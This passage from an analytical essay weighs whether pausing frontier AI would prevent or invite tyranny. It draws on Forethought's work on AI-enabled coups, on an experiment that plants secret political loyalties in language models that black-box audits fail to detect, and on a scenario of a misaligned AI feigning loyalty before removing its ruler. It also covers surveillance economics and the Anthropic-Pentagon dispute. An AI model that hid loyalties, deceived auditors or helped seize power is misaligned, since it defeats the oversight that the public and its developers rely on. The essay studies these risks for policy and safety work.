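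Ball replied that aviation regulators check a plane's many parts against detailed standards, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that it will never crash. Nobody has such standards, he said, for a machine that can do almost anything. He also said that an AI regulator would need authority over almost everything, and that industries that felt threatened by AI would use the regulator as a "cudgel" against new technology, for instance by demanding proof that a model would not put anyone out of work.

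He then conceded that he would not worry much about the outcome if the nine justices of the Supreme Court had to vote in public on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world, although he would not support the law. He expected trouble from a panel of union representatives and other interested parties with a vague duty to prevent harm. Tegmark said he would gladly start with a single light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a model would not overthrow the US government. On this narrow question the two were closer than their positions on the Statement suggest, because Ball fears a regulator more the broader its mandate is, and Tegmark was willing to accept a narrow one. But Ball was right that Tegmark spent little of the debate defending the Statement itself, which sets a much higher bar than a licence.

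When asked for his nightmare, Ball named tyranny rather than losing the AI race to China. He described a society like that of the Middle Ages, in which a few people control the tools of violence, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and most people have little say over their own lives. He thought many kinds of regulation, including licensing, would make this "substantially likelier". He did not explain how, but his essay from the following year, *2023* (2026), suggests a likely reason. Ball argues there that training a model to have good judgement means making choices about ethics and politics, so a government that decides what counts as "alignment" is also deciding which values the public's machines may express. An official who had to certify a superintelligence as safe would find it hard to avoid that decision. Ball adds that actions the US government had recently taken against the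 AI industry confirmed many of his fears. Those actions are evidence that officials will misuse power over AI, but no pause was in force, so they are also evidence that officials can do so without one.

His position depends heavily on what superintelligence can do. In the same essay, he says he would support a ban if he believed that an AI could go almost overnight from present knowledge to fully developed molecular engineering, the building of machines atom by atom. He does not believe this, because he thinks intelligence alone cannot replace experiments, capital and knowledge that companies keep secret or never write down. For similar reasons, he put the chance of AI taking control and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments did nothing.

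If Ball is right about these limits, Dickens's scenario of a small agency whose superintelligence defeats an army also becomes much less likely, which weakens the reply. But Ball's fear of a sanctioned monopoly then needs a different basis, because the monopoly's AI would face the same limits. The best basis is that a government already has soldiers, police and courts, and adding the only advanced AI to those could be dangerous even if the AI could never win a war by itself. Ball's new team at OpenAI works on this wider problem. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), Ball says its main question is how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights as AI transforms it.

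### Different pauses carry different dangers

Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024, has no general objection to slowing down. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, given that ageing and disease will kill them if nothing changes. His models often favour reaching the threshold of superintelligence quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper an argument for "AI accelerationism". Bostrom says his models do not on their own support any particular policy.

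He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong, including that governments create "a strong control apparatus" and the future becomes more totalitarian. He gives this risk two sentences and doesn't estimate how likely it is. A pause supporter replied with much the same comparison to weapons controls that Yudkowsky makes, and added that large data centres are no harder to control than weapons at present. But Matthew Barnett's argument is about what happens later, once small data centres are enough.

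More usefully, Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. His comparison includes the risk of a self-coup, in which a leader already in office seizes powers the law does not allow.

| Kind of pause | Enforcement | Self-coups and military AI | Risk that it never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer slows down alone | None | Little added risk | Low, since it ends when a rival catches up |
| One government imposes a moratorium | National regulation | Higher, especially if military projects are exempt | Higher |
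| Countries agree on a ban | Worldwide verification | Possibly lower than under one government's moratorium | Highest, since nobody could continue elsewhere |

If a national moratorium exempted security work, the most advanced AI would move from companies to the armed forces, where there is less public oversight. That is a shorter route to tyranny than the world government that Belrose and Matthew Barnett fear, because it requires no global institution. A ban on every country's frontier projects might prevent it, but Bostrom thinks the enforcement regime could itself become a global totalitarian system. Closing the military exemption would make that regime stronger, because inspectors would need access to the sites that governments most want to keep secret.

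The leading developer could avoid both problems by slowing down voluntarily, but Bostrom estimates that its lead is only a few months. He also suggests a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres are idle. Governments could do this without tracking small clusters or banning research. The suspension would allow far less time than MIRI thinks is needed to solve the alignment problem.

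## Could a small group seize power with AI and keep control of it?

Pause advocates fear that the head of a company or a government will use AI to seize power, and critics fear that the people enforcing a pause will. Both fears depend on AI letting a handful of people do what has always taken thousands. Tom Davidson, who studies AI and power at Forethought, a research centre in Oxford, told 80,000 Hours that plotters attempted about 400 coups in the second half of the twentieth century and that more than 200 succeeded. Most of those coups happened in countries that were not full democracies, and all of them needed people willing to take part.

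In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson thinks a coup can succeed with the support of a tenth of the army, even if most of the rest prefer the old government. His explanation draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers from the same country don't want to shoot at one another, so when somebody announces a coup, most of them try to work out who will win and join that side. The plotters therefore have to make victory look settled. They capture the radio station, occupy a few important buildings and announce that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it becomes true, because soldiers who prefer the old government don't know how many others feel as they do and join the side that seems to be winning.

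Even a tenth of an army is a lot of people for coup plotters to win over, and the new rulers then need civil servants, police and workers to keep working. After one coup in Ghana, discontent was so widespread that the officers handed power to a more democratic government. American soldiers would be especially hard to recruit for a coup, since they are loyal to the Constitution and expect one another to be. An elected leader can try to seize power without soldiers by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists, as happened in Venezuela, but that takes years, and the leader has to keep giving supporters reasons they can accept.

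### Three ways to do without supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could end this dependence. They assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. Some of their scenarios also assume robots that can fully replace soldiers. These capabilities were far beyond the AI of April 2025, when they wrote, but the assumption about hacking seems less remote now that OpenAI's agents have broken into outside companies.

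The most open way to seize power is to give an institution an AI workforce that obeys its leader, which can be done without hiding anything. Suppose a country hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state is also commander-in-chief, so officials train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. When the two conflict, some robots will carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. Davidson told the podcast AXRP that a robot army loyal to the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he could not be confident that the text rules it out. Loyalty from a tenth of the robots might be enough if the others did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

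A leader who couldn't get away with that might rely on a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group. The system would behave normally until it had a chance to help them. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the person most likely to try this. Today hundreds of people help to build a leading model, and some of them would probably notice a hidden loyalty. But once AI does most of that work, the chief executive could order it to hide a loyalty in the next model. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to the systems they design for the army.

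The remaining route is exclusive access, which doesn't require AI in the army. If a few people keep the strongest AI to themselves, they can use it to plan a takeover, develop weapons or break into military computers, while their opponents have nothing as good. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leading developer might be able to run hundreds of millions of copies of such a system. An executive who secretly diverted 1% of the computing power would have the equivalent of at least a million brilliant people plotting full time. Forethought expects access to narrow because training costs are rising and because the first company to automate its own research could pull far ahead. Companies will also have legitimate safety reasons not to release the most dangerous abilities.

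These routes reinforce one another, as in a Forethought story set in 2030. The US government puts all frontier AI work under one authority, Project Prometheus, and appoints a director with very broad powers. Once the project's AI can improve itself, the director gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. When he begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon, his private AI adviser proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he gives the order. Outside testers miss the hidden loyalty because nobody else has AI good enough to detect it. The military then deploys drones, tanks and communications networks that all share this loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, the director has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

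He never recruits anybody. He also starts without a plan to rule, and Davidson expects the same in a real case. Somebody would keep gathering influence for reasons that seem good at the time, and late in the process find that a coup is only one more step. But other people in the story have several chances to stop him. The officials who appointed him could have divided his authority, and legislators could have insisted that the army buy from a second supplier.

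The trouble starts with centralisation, which also matters to the dispute over a pause. In three of Forethought's five stories of successful coups, a government first takes control of AI development. In a fourth, a company gains enough wealth and robots to overpower the state. In the last, officers hack an AI adviser used by most of the military and have it tell everyone that the coup has already succeeded, the same role the radio station plays in Singh's account. The three stories about centralisation are a warning against a national race to superintelligence, which Barnett and Scher rated as carrying a high risk of lock-in. They are just as much a warning against a pause that ends with one official project doing all the work, as MIRI's researchers would like.

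Keeping power is a separate problem from seizing it, but AI could remove some of the usual ways in which dictatorships end. A ruler with reliably loyal robots would not depend on soldiers who might change sides, and a general strike would achieve little if the ruler could replace the strikers. Forethought says a ruler could also leave AI systems to pursue the same goals far into the future, so the regime might survive the ruler's death. The threat from foreign enemies is harder to rule out. Davidson points out that other countries rarely manage to reverse a coup even in a weak state, and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power, which is a good reason to expect a new regime to survive its first years. To last indefinitely, the regime would also need its country to have a lead in AI that no rival could close, and Forethought says only that very rapid progress might provide one.

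### Safeguards that need no pause

Forethought proposes a long list of safeguards, and developers and governments could adopt all of them while AI development continued.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup | An AI workforce that obeys its leader in everything | People may disagree about what the law requires |
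| Divide command of military AI among many officers | One person ordering the robots to take over | A leader can call divided command slow or disloyal |
| Build military AI with models from several independent developers | One developer's hidden loyalty spreading through the army | Several developers must have comparable AI |
| Let auditors examine models, training data and code | Secret loyalties | Methods of detection are immature |
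| Have several people approve and record changes to a model | An executive secretly altering it | Researchers may work more slowly |
| Give employees, auditors and legislators access to the strongest AI | Exclusive access | Wider access makes theft and misuse easier |

A leader bent on taking power could try to remove these protections. Forethought thinks they would still help, because removing them would alert people with the power to object, and because many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy opportunity. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a coup probably won't happen, because power is still widely shared and nearly everyone who has some would lose it if one person took over, so they have good reason to agree on protections now.

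A pause could allow more time to put protections in place, which has to happen before AI can help much with a coup. It would also stop one company from pulling far ahead of the rest by having its AI build the next model. It would do much less to stop a president who ordered robots that ran on existing models. Davidson told AXRP that several competing projects under careful regulation would probably be best for preventing coups. He said a well-designed central project might also be safer than the present situation, because so little restrains the companies now.

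### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

A secret loyalty would be a poor basis for a coup if auditors could easily find it. Researchers have begun to study how hard such loyalties are to find. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others looked for them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that tools for examining a model's internal workings could uncover the objectives, but simply questioning the model under realistic conditions never did.

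Lamerton and Roger then trained models to be loyal to a particular politician. They used three open-weight Qwen-2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and trained each on 60,237 artificial conversations. In some of these, the user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, and the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. In the rest, the user either did not hold such views or favoured a different politician, and the model refused. In new conversations where the user held extreme views that would benefit the chosen politician, the trained models encouraged the user to act about 70% of the time. They did so in at most 1 conversation in 100 when the politician was someone else.

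The two researchers then acted as an auditor who could talk to a model but not look inside it. They tried five techniques, including asking directly about hidden loyalties and writing the opening words of an answer for the model to finish. They tested seven models, including some variants with different training data. When the auditor did not know which politician the model served, the techniques exposed nothing in 3,150 answers. Knowing what kind of conversation would trigger the behaviour made no difference. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful test exposed the loyalty in 5 out of 30 answers, but most of the others rarely or never did.

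An auditor could test for loyalty to every plausible beneficiary, but with 100 possible beneficiaries, 50 possible triggers and 20 test conversations for each combination, this would take 100,000 conversations. The tests can also raise false alarms. When Lamerton and Roger told Petri, an automated auditing program, exactly what to look for, it drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its runs on the three main models. But it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of its runs on the smallest model before anyone had trained that model to be loyal.

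Inspecting the training data was more promising. Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted conversations with increasing amounts of ordinary chat and trained new models on the mixtures. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rate 100 random conversations from each mixture by how worrying each one was.

| Planted share of the training data | How often the loyalty appeared when triggered | Planted conversations among those with the top rating |
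|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

A random sample of 100 conversations from the last mixture would contain only about three planted ones, but a single one could be enough to start an investigation. Auditors would have to see the real data, though, and an executive who was planting a loyalty would want to show them a clean copy. Lamerton and Roger also warn that newer techniques can hide a trait in data that looks innocent. The MIRI draft would give inspectors supervised access to all the training data for medium-sized runs, which might help to expose a plot. An ordinary law could require the same access without limiting anyone's training.

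These results concern a narrow loyalty, which appears in one kind of conversation and produces one kind of behavior. A coup would need a much broader one. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes loyalties by how far the model judges for itself when to act and how freely it chooses what to do. Even the narrow loyalty was fairly hard to plant. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 900 examples to teach a model to answer one fixed phrase with another every time, but the loyalty took about 60,000 and still appeared only 70% of the time. But they were two researchers using small models that were already old, and a company with an automated research staff could do far more. The experiment is good evidence that auditors cannot clear a model just by talking to it, but weak evidence that anybody could plant a loyalty broad enough for a coup.

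Something milder than a secret loyalty has already appeared in public use. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that a frontier model consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. It is mildly reassuring that someone noticed, but a habit that shows up in everyday use is easier to spot than a loyalty designed to survive an audit.

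### Rivals, refusals and guesswork

A coup might fail because the plotters wouldn't be the only people with AI. Davidson agrees that even two independent developers would provide much of this protection. He suggested on the AXRP podcast that their models could audit each other, or that one company's AI could operate a military robot while another's had the power to shut it down. But he worries that the gap between developers could suddenly widen. If companies release models six or twelve months after building them, and AI is by then speeding up its own development, the public's AI might be hopelessly behind. Rival developers are also little help against a president who openly decides which software the army's robots run.

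AI systems might also refuse to help with a power grab. Developers already train models to turn down many requests, and Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he sees no particular technical reason why developers couldn't train models to follow the law. He thinks this safeguard could sustain itself, because a plotter would need AI to build an obedient AI, and every available system would refuse. One weakness is that developers have internal versions with few restrictions, which many employees can use. He considers that tolerable as long as many people have access and can watch one another, but dangerous if only one person has access.

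It is also hard to say what a law-abiding AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when people disagree about who the lawful authority is. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, saw a danger in too much obedience to the law, since the United States exists because colonists broke British law. If California tried to secede illegally, an automated army would have to take a side, and Davidson acknowledged that whoever trained it would have chosen that side in advance, perhaps without meaning to. A safeguard against coups could therefore make the existing order harder to change, which is a mild form of the lock-in it is supposed to prevent.

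Ordinary conspiracies leak, but Davidson expects leaks to be less of an obstacle for someone who needs no human accomplices. Companies have also drawn many employees into illegal schemes one step at a time, as Volkswagen did when its engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. Davidson is more concerned with the technical obstacles to a company coup. An army uses hundreds of systems, and its contractors would check many of them. A stored copy of a disloyal model could also incriminate the plotters years later, when somebody invented a better test. A president working in the open would have none of these problems, so Davidson considers that route easier in this respect.

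Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an AI-enabled coup, because none has ever been staged. Ordinary coups offer limited guidance, since they depend on how human soldiers behave, and AI would change that. Davidson would not give 80,000 Hours a probability for the United States, but said he couldn't be confident it was below 1%. He told AXRP 10%, and called the figure "very made up". To explain it, he imagined two uncertain steps, each with a 40% chance, which gives a 16% chance of both. He then wondered whether to add the chances of the company route and the presidential route. If each had a 16% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 29%.

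One well-informed researcher gave answers loose enough to allow a coup risk of 29%, 10% or 1%, and the difference matters to the case for a pause. Suppose, generously, that every such coup led to lasting tyranny and that enforcing a pause carried a 5% risk of it. To be safer than racing, a pause would have to cut the later risk by about 13% if the risk from racing were 29%, and by about 47% if it were 10%. If it were 1%, no cut would be enough.

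### Would a superintelligence obey its would-be ruler?

In all these stories, the AI does what its owner wants. One pause advocate thinks that a superintelligence almost certainly wouldn't, and that anyone who tried to use one to rule the world would probably die along with everyone else.

A developer who could build a superintelligence that served one man well would have solved nearly all of the alignment problem, though for him instead of for humanity. Suppose a billionaire orders a superintelligence to make Mars habitable. If it follows only the words, it may dismantle the Earth for materials. He can add exceptions, but no list will cover everything he would want to keep, so the machine has to infer what he means. His wishes contradict one another and change with his mood and with how a question is phrased. He may give an order when drunk that he would regret in the morning. The machine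 can also talk him into many things, so it constantly shapes the wishes it is supposed to serve. To serve him well, it would have to care about what he would want after careful reflection and what kind of person he was becoming. If the developer fell slightly short of this, the billionaire would probably fare no better than anyone else.

The pause advocate accepts that completely solving AI alignment could create a real danger of one person ruling permanently, but expects the AI race to kill everyone before developers solve it.

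This is a good argument against trying to rule forever through an AI with unrestricted control over the planet, but it is less convincing about the coup itself. Telling robots to surround a palace is a fairly ordinary order, and AI models already follow many ordinary instructions sensibly. A ruler could also stop short of superintelligence. One reader replied that a stable dictatorship needs weaker AI than human extinction does, since the dictator mainly needs to watch people and staff a security force.

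Davidson thinks the danger of someone seizing power with AI is connected to the danger of losing control of AI. He told AXRP that a president would be unwise to give an army to an AI he knew was misaligned. But most people who fear losing control worry about AI that only seems aligned, which a president could easily trust. Davidson told 80,000 Hours about an "unholy alliance" in which a misaligned AI pretends to be secretly loyal to a power-hungry human. The AI helps him take over, encourages him to deploy it throughout the military, and later removes him. Davidson compared this to the Spanish conquistadors, who helped local groups gain power over one another and then took power for themselves.

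A plotter would also be unusually careless in supervising AI. He would have to train it to deceive auditors and rush it into the army before anyone examined it closely. He couldn't ask many people to monitor it, because most of them would oppose the plot.

Filan suggested that this ought to scare plotters off, because anyone who hides a loyalty in an AI system learns that such a system can hide one, possibly from them. A chief executive who already has a pleasant life might not accept even a one-in-twenty chance of causing a catastrophe. Davidson replied that a company's own tests could be much better than those of outside auditors, so the company might fool the auditors without being fooled by its own AI. But he agreed that a company that feared misalignment would hesitate to push its AI into the army, and that this gave some hope, though he usually assumes that companies won't be worried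 enough.

Another reader concluded from the comparison that a coup might be the best thing that could happen, if it would end the race and a dictatorship would destroy much less of the future's value than extinction would. But a coup in one country would not stop a rival country from racing, and the plotter's carelessness would make a takeover by AI more likely in the meantime. It also isn't obvious that a human ruler would be better than an AI one. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson notes that a person who decides to seize the world is probably less moral than the average person. An AI's takeover would likewise suggest that attempts to align it had failed.

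### What is left of the reply if nobody can control superintelligence

The disagreement over control changes how much of the case for a pause can rest on tyranny. Let *w* be the chance that racing leads to lasting tyranny through AI weaker than superintelligence. Let *c* be the chance that somebody can control a superintelligence when it arrives, and *t* the chance that this control leads to lasting tyranny. The total risk of tyranny from racing is then

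*r* = *w* + (1 − *w*) × *c* × *t*.

In the earlier example, which left out weaker AI, the chance of control was one in four and the chance that control would lead to tyranny was 80%, so the risk was 20%. If the chance of control is only one in twenty, the risk falls to 4%, which is less than a 5% risk from enforcing the pause. Racing would then be more likely than pausing to lead to tyranny only if weaker AI added a risk of more than about 1%. If nobody could ever control a superintelligence, weaker AI would have to carry a risk of more than 5% by itself. Both thresholds assume that the pause removes all later danger of tyranny, which is the most favourable assumption for its supporters.

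Pause advocates therefore can't fully press both the warning that AI can't be controlled and the warning that a small group could use it to keep power. Someone who thinks control is impossible can still argue powerfully for a pause, but mainly on the grounds that the race would kill everyone. The coups Davidson fears would also support that case, because many would end with the AI removing the ruler.

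If superintelligence is possible but uncontrollable, a dictator who took power with weaker AI could keep it only by stopping everyone in the world from building superintelligence. If other countries kept racing, one of them would eventually build it and lose control of it, and the dictatorship would end along with the rest of humanity. Any lasting tyranny would therefore involve a halt to AI development. This partly supports critics' fear of whoever enforces a halt, but it is no reason to prefer the race, which on the same assumption ends in extinction.

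The danger from weaker AI also depends on when a pause begins and what it covers. A limit on training would prevent coups that need AI nobody has built yet. But the pause that Hendrycks proposes would leave existing models in use and would not by itself keep them out of the army. If those models were already good enough to replace soldiers, rules about who commands military robots and who supplies their software would do more to prevent a coup than the limit on training.

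## Would a pause prevent AI-enabled surveillance states?

Governments can use AI surveillance to stay in power without robot soldiers or a coup. Pause advocates count this among the dangers of an AI race, but police and intelligence services would keep their current models during a pause. The protection a pause offers therefore depends on how much repression today's AI already makes possible.

### Why listening used to cost more than recording

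Governments could record people cheaply long before AI could make sense of the recordings. Paying people to listen, recognise faces and connect files was expensive. If a country of 100 million people records ten minutes of phone calls per person each day, it collects nearly 17 million hours of talk, and listening to it all once would take about two million people working eight-hour shifts. A security service with an ordinary budget has to pick its suspects first and listen only to them.

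A language model could process the calls for far less money. Ten minutes of talk is roughly 1,500 words, or about 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that such models read. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A model with 32 billion parameters, the size of the largest one Lamerton and Roger tested, would need about 1.3 × 10^22 operations to read a day's calls. Around 150 H100 chips could do that every day, with some more to turn the speech into text. At 2025 prices, the 150 chips would cost less than $5 million. This is a rough estimate, and a model of that size would misunderstand plenty of what it read. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be tiny compared with the wages of two million listeners.

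Having to pick suspects first also gave people some protection, because investigators could learn little about what a suspect had done before the investigation began. According to the explainer *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?*, AI and mass recording together let the authorities inspect a target's past behaviour. Someone who decides to oppose the government next year could then be exposed by what they said this year, when they had no reason to be careful.

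### From a recording to an arrest

Recording people doesn't require AI, and software took over much of the work of identifying them years ago. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 contract in which a city police department in China's north-eastern Heilongjiang province ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

Current language models can also do much of the reading and linking. They can summarise a transcript, match files about the same person and write up a profile. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, the terms for military users allowed them to use it for analysing foreign intelligence and for some kinds of intelligence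 collection.

Prediction is harder, mainly because so few people plan a protest. Suppose 3,000 of those 30 million people are planning one, and a program correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 2,700 organisers and about 300,000 people who were planning nothing, so more than 99% of its suspects would be false alarms. In a country with independent courts, that would make the program nearly useless. A regime that doesn't mind frightening innocent people could send a warning to everyone on the list, or have a language model read their messages to narrow the list down.

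Punishment still depends heavily on people. Ordinary software can block a bank card or a train ticket purchase, but an arrest takes police officers, who may be too few or may refuse to carry it out.

### What facial recognition did to protest in China

Beraja and his fellow economists provided the first systematic evidence on whether police AI makes a regime safer. They searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. They compared these with 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China that news media reported between 2014 and 2020.

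They found that unrest led the police to buy more AI, mostly in the following three months. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations and purchases of high-resolution cameras by about 0.4. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol.

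Finding out whether the AI reduced unrest was harder. The police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if AI causes protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people turn out to protest but not what the police bought months earlier. They tested whether weather that usually makes unrest more likely had less effect in places where the police already owned more AI. An extra standard deviation of police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and an equal increase in a combined measure of AI and cameras cut it by at least half.

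Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. This fits the economics, since a camera only adds more recordings unless a person or program can identify the people in them. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology.

The estimate for AI alone is fairly imprecise. It is statistically significant at the 5% level in two of the four versions the economists ran and narrowly misses that threshold in the other two. Their counts of unrest also come from news reports in China, where the government censors the news. The economists respond that censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

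A more important limit is that China was a secure dictatorship before its police bought any of this technology. The study is good evidence that AI can help such a regime suppress unrest, but it cannot show that AI would turn a democracy into a dictatorship or make any regime permanent. The economists also say they do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI.

They also found that police contracts led AI companies to develop more software. Two years after a company won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for shops and other commercial customers. Companies with such contracts also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A surveillance state can therefore improve the technology it relies on by buying it, and much of that technology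 is specialised software that a limit on training the largest general models would not cover.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In the United States, a disagreement about AI surveillance went to court in 2026. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using national security versions of Anthropic's Claude since March 2025. In July 2025, it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were only contractual, as Anthropic could not directly see how the department used the models and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

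In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called these concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use a law on essential production to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

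Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

The courts reached different conclusions. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, without first giving the company a chance to respond. The judge accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers, but found no reasonable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its models. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation, according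 to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). These judges took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic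 out of its contracts.

The dispute suggests that a company's refusal to allow some uses of its AI is a weak safeguard, because a government can punish that company and buy from one that agrees. It is not evidence that the department planned to spy on Americans. The department asked only for lawful uses, and the two sides were fighting over who should decide what Claude could do.

Davidson also favours training AI to refuse as a protection against coups, but this has a similar weakness. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic helped to fix this. That was sensible for a health agency, but a customer with worse motives would also want a model that refuses less, and might be powerful enough to get one.

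A pause would not have prevented any of this, because the models were already in use, as were those of suppliers that had raised no concerns. A law against mass surveillance would offer more protection than a contract, because it would bind the government no matter whose AI it used.

### Existing AI may already be enough

According to one writer on the concentration of power, lasting totalitarian rule would need only three technologies: surveillance of everyone, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted internal security. None of them requires superintelligence, so a pause meant to prevent human extinction could begin early enough for that purpose but too late to prevent tyranny.

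The MIRI draft would do little to prevent AI-enabled surveillance. Scher and colleagues want to halt dangerous advances while preserving access to AI applications they consider safe today. If a government wanted to read every phone call in the country, it would have to keep its 150 chips in a monitored facility. But the inspectors would be looking for forbidden training, and running an existing model is not training. The government could also adapt an existing model to police work, as long as the additional training stayed under the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP. Hendrycks's proposal is no stricter in this respect, and the voice models it exempts include some that turn speech into searchable text.

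Even fairly poor surveillance can break up a large secret group. Suppose each member of an opposition group has the same chance of giving it away, independently of the others.

| Chance that each member gives the group away | Chance that a group of 3 stays hidden | Chance that a group of 20 stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 12% |
| 30% | 34% | Less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

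Weak AI would be enough to expose most opposition groups of 20 people, while stronger AI would mainly help catch the very small groups that weak AI misses. Bringing down a government usually takes many people, so a regime might get most of the protection it wants from the AI it can already buy.

The calculation leaves out protests that don't depend on secrecy. When half a million people fill the streets, the police may know every name and still not have enough officers to stop them. This shortage gives pause advocates their best answer, which is that later models would make repression cheaper and more complete, mainly by replacing the people who carry it out. The Chinese police departments hired fewer officers after buying AI, but they still hired some. Language models can now do much of the desk work those officers did. Replacing the officers who make arrests would probably take robots as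 well as better AI.

Foreign rivals are another obstacle that existing AI may not remove. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by 80,000 Hours, notes that no totalitarian state has come close to eliminating outside competition along with resistance and social change at home. Reading citizens' messages does little against another country's army, so existing AI probably wouldn't give a regime the lead over its rivals it would need to last indefinitely. A pause would make such a lead harder to gain.

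The evidence for this answer is thin. Beraja and colleagues found a larger effect where the police had cameras as well as AI, which suggests that police repress unrest more effectively when they are better equipped. But they compared better-equipped police forces with worse-equipped ones, not stronger AI with weaker AI. Their study supports the objection more directly, because they found that facial-recognition software from the 2010s had already reduced unrest. The claim that future models would help much more is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about what those models could do.

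Tyranny based on existing AI also has to go on both sides of the comparison between racing and pausing. Let *x* be the chance that the models people already have lead to lasting tyranny, and let *r*, *e* and *s* now cover only the other causes. The two totals are

racing: *x* + (1 − *x*)*r*

pausing: *x* + (1 − *x*)(*e* + (1 − *e*)*s*).

Because *x* appears in both, it makes the choice matter less but doesn't change which path is safer. Suppose *x* is 10%, *r* is 20%, *e* is 5% and *s* is 10%. Racing then carries a 28% risk and pausing about 23%, a difference of about 5 percentage points. Blaming the surveillance states entirely on the race would mean comparing 28% with 14.5%, which would make the benefit of a pause look nearly three times as large as it is.

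This assumes that a pause doesn't change *x*. A long pause might raise *x* if governments spent the extra years learning to get more out of old models, or lower it if citizens used the time to restrict what their governments may record and how they may use the recordings. Amodei called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" in January 2026, and a democracy could draw that line with or without a pause. In a country like China, the limits would have to come from the same officials who buy the surveillance cameras.

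## Would competition keep a few companies from controlling advanced AI?

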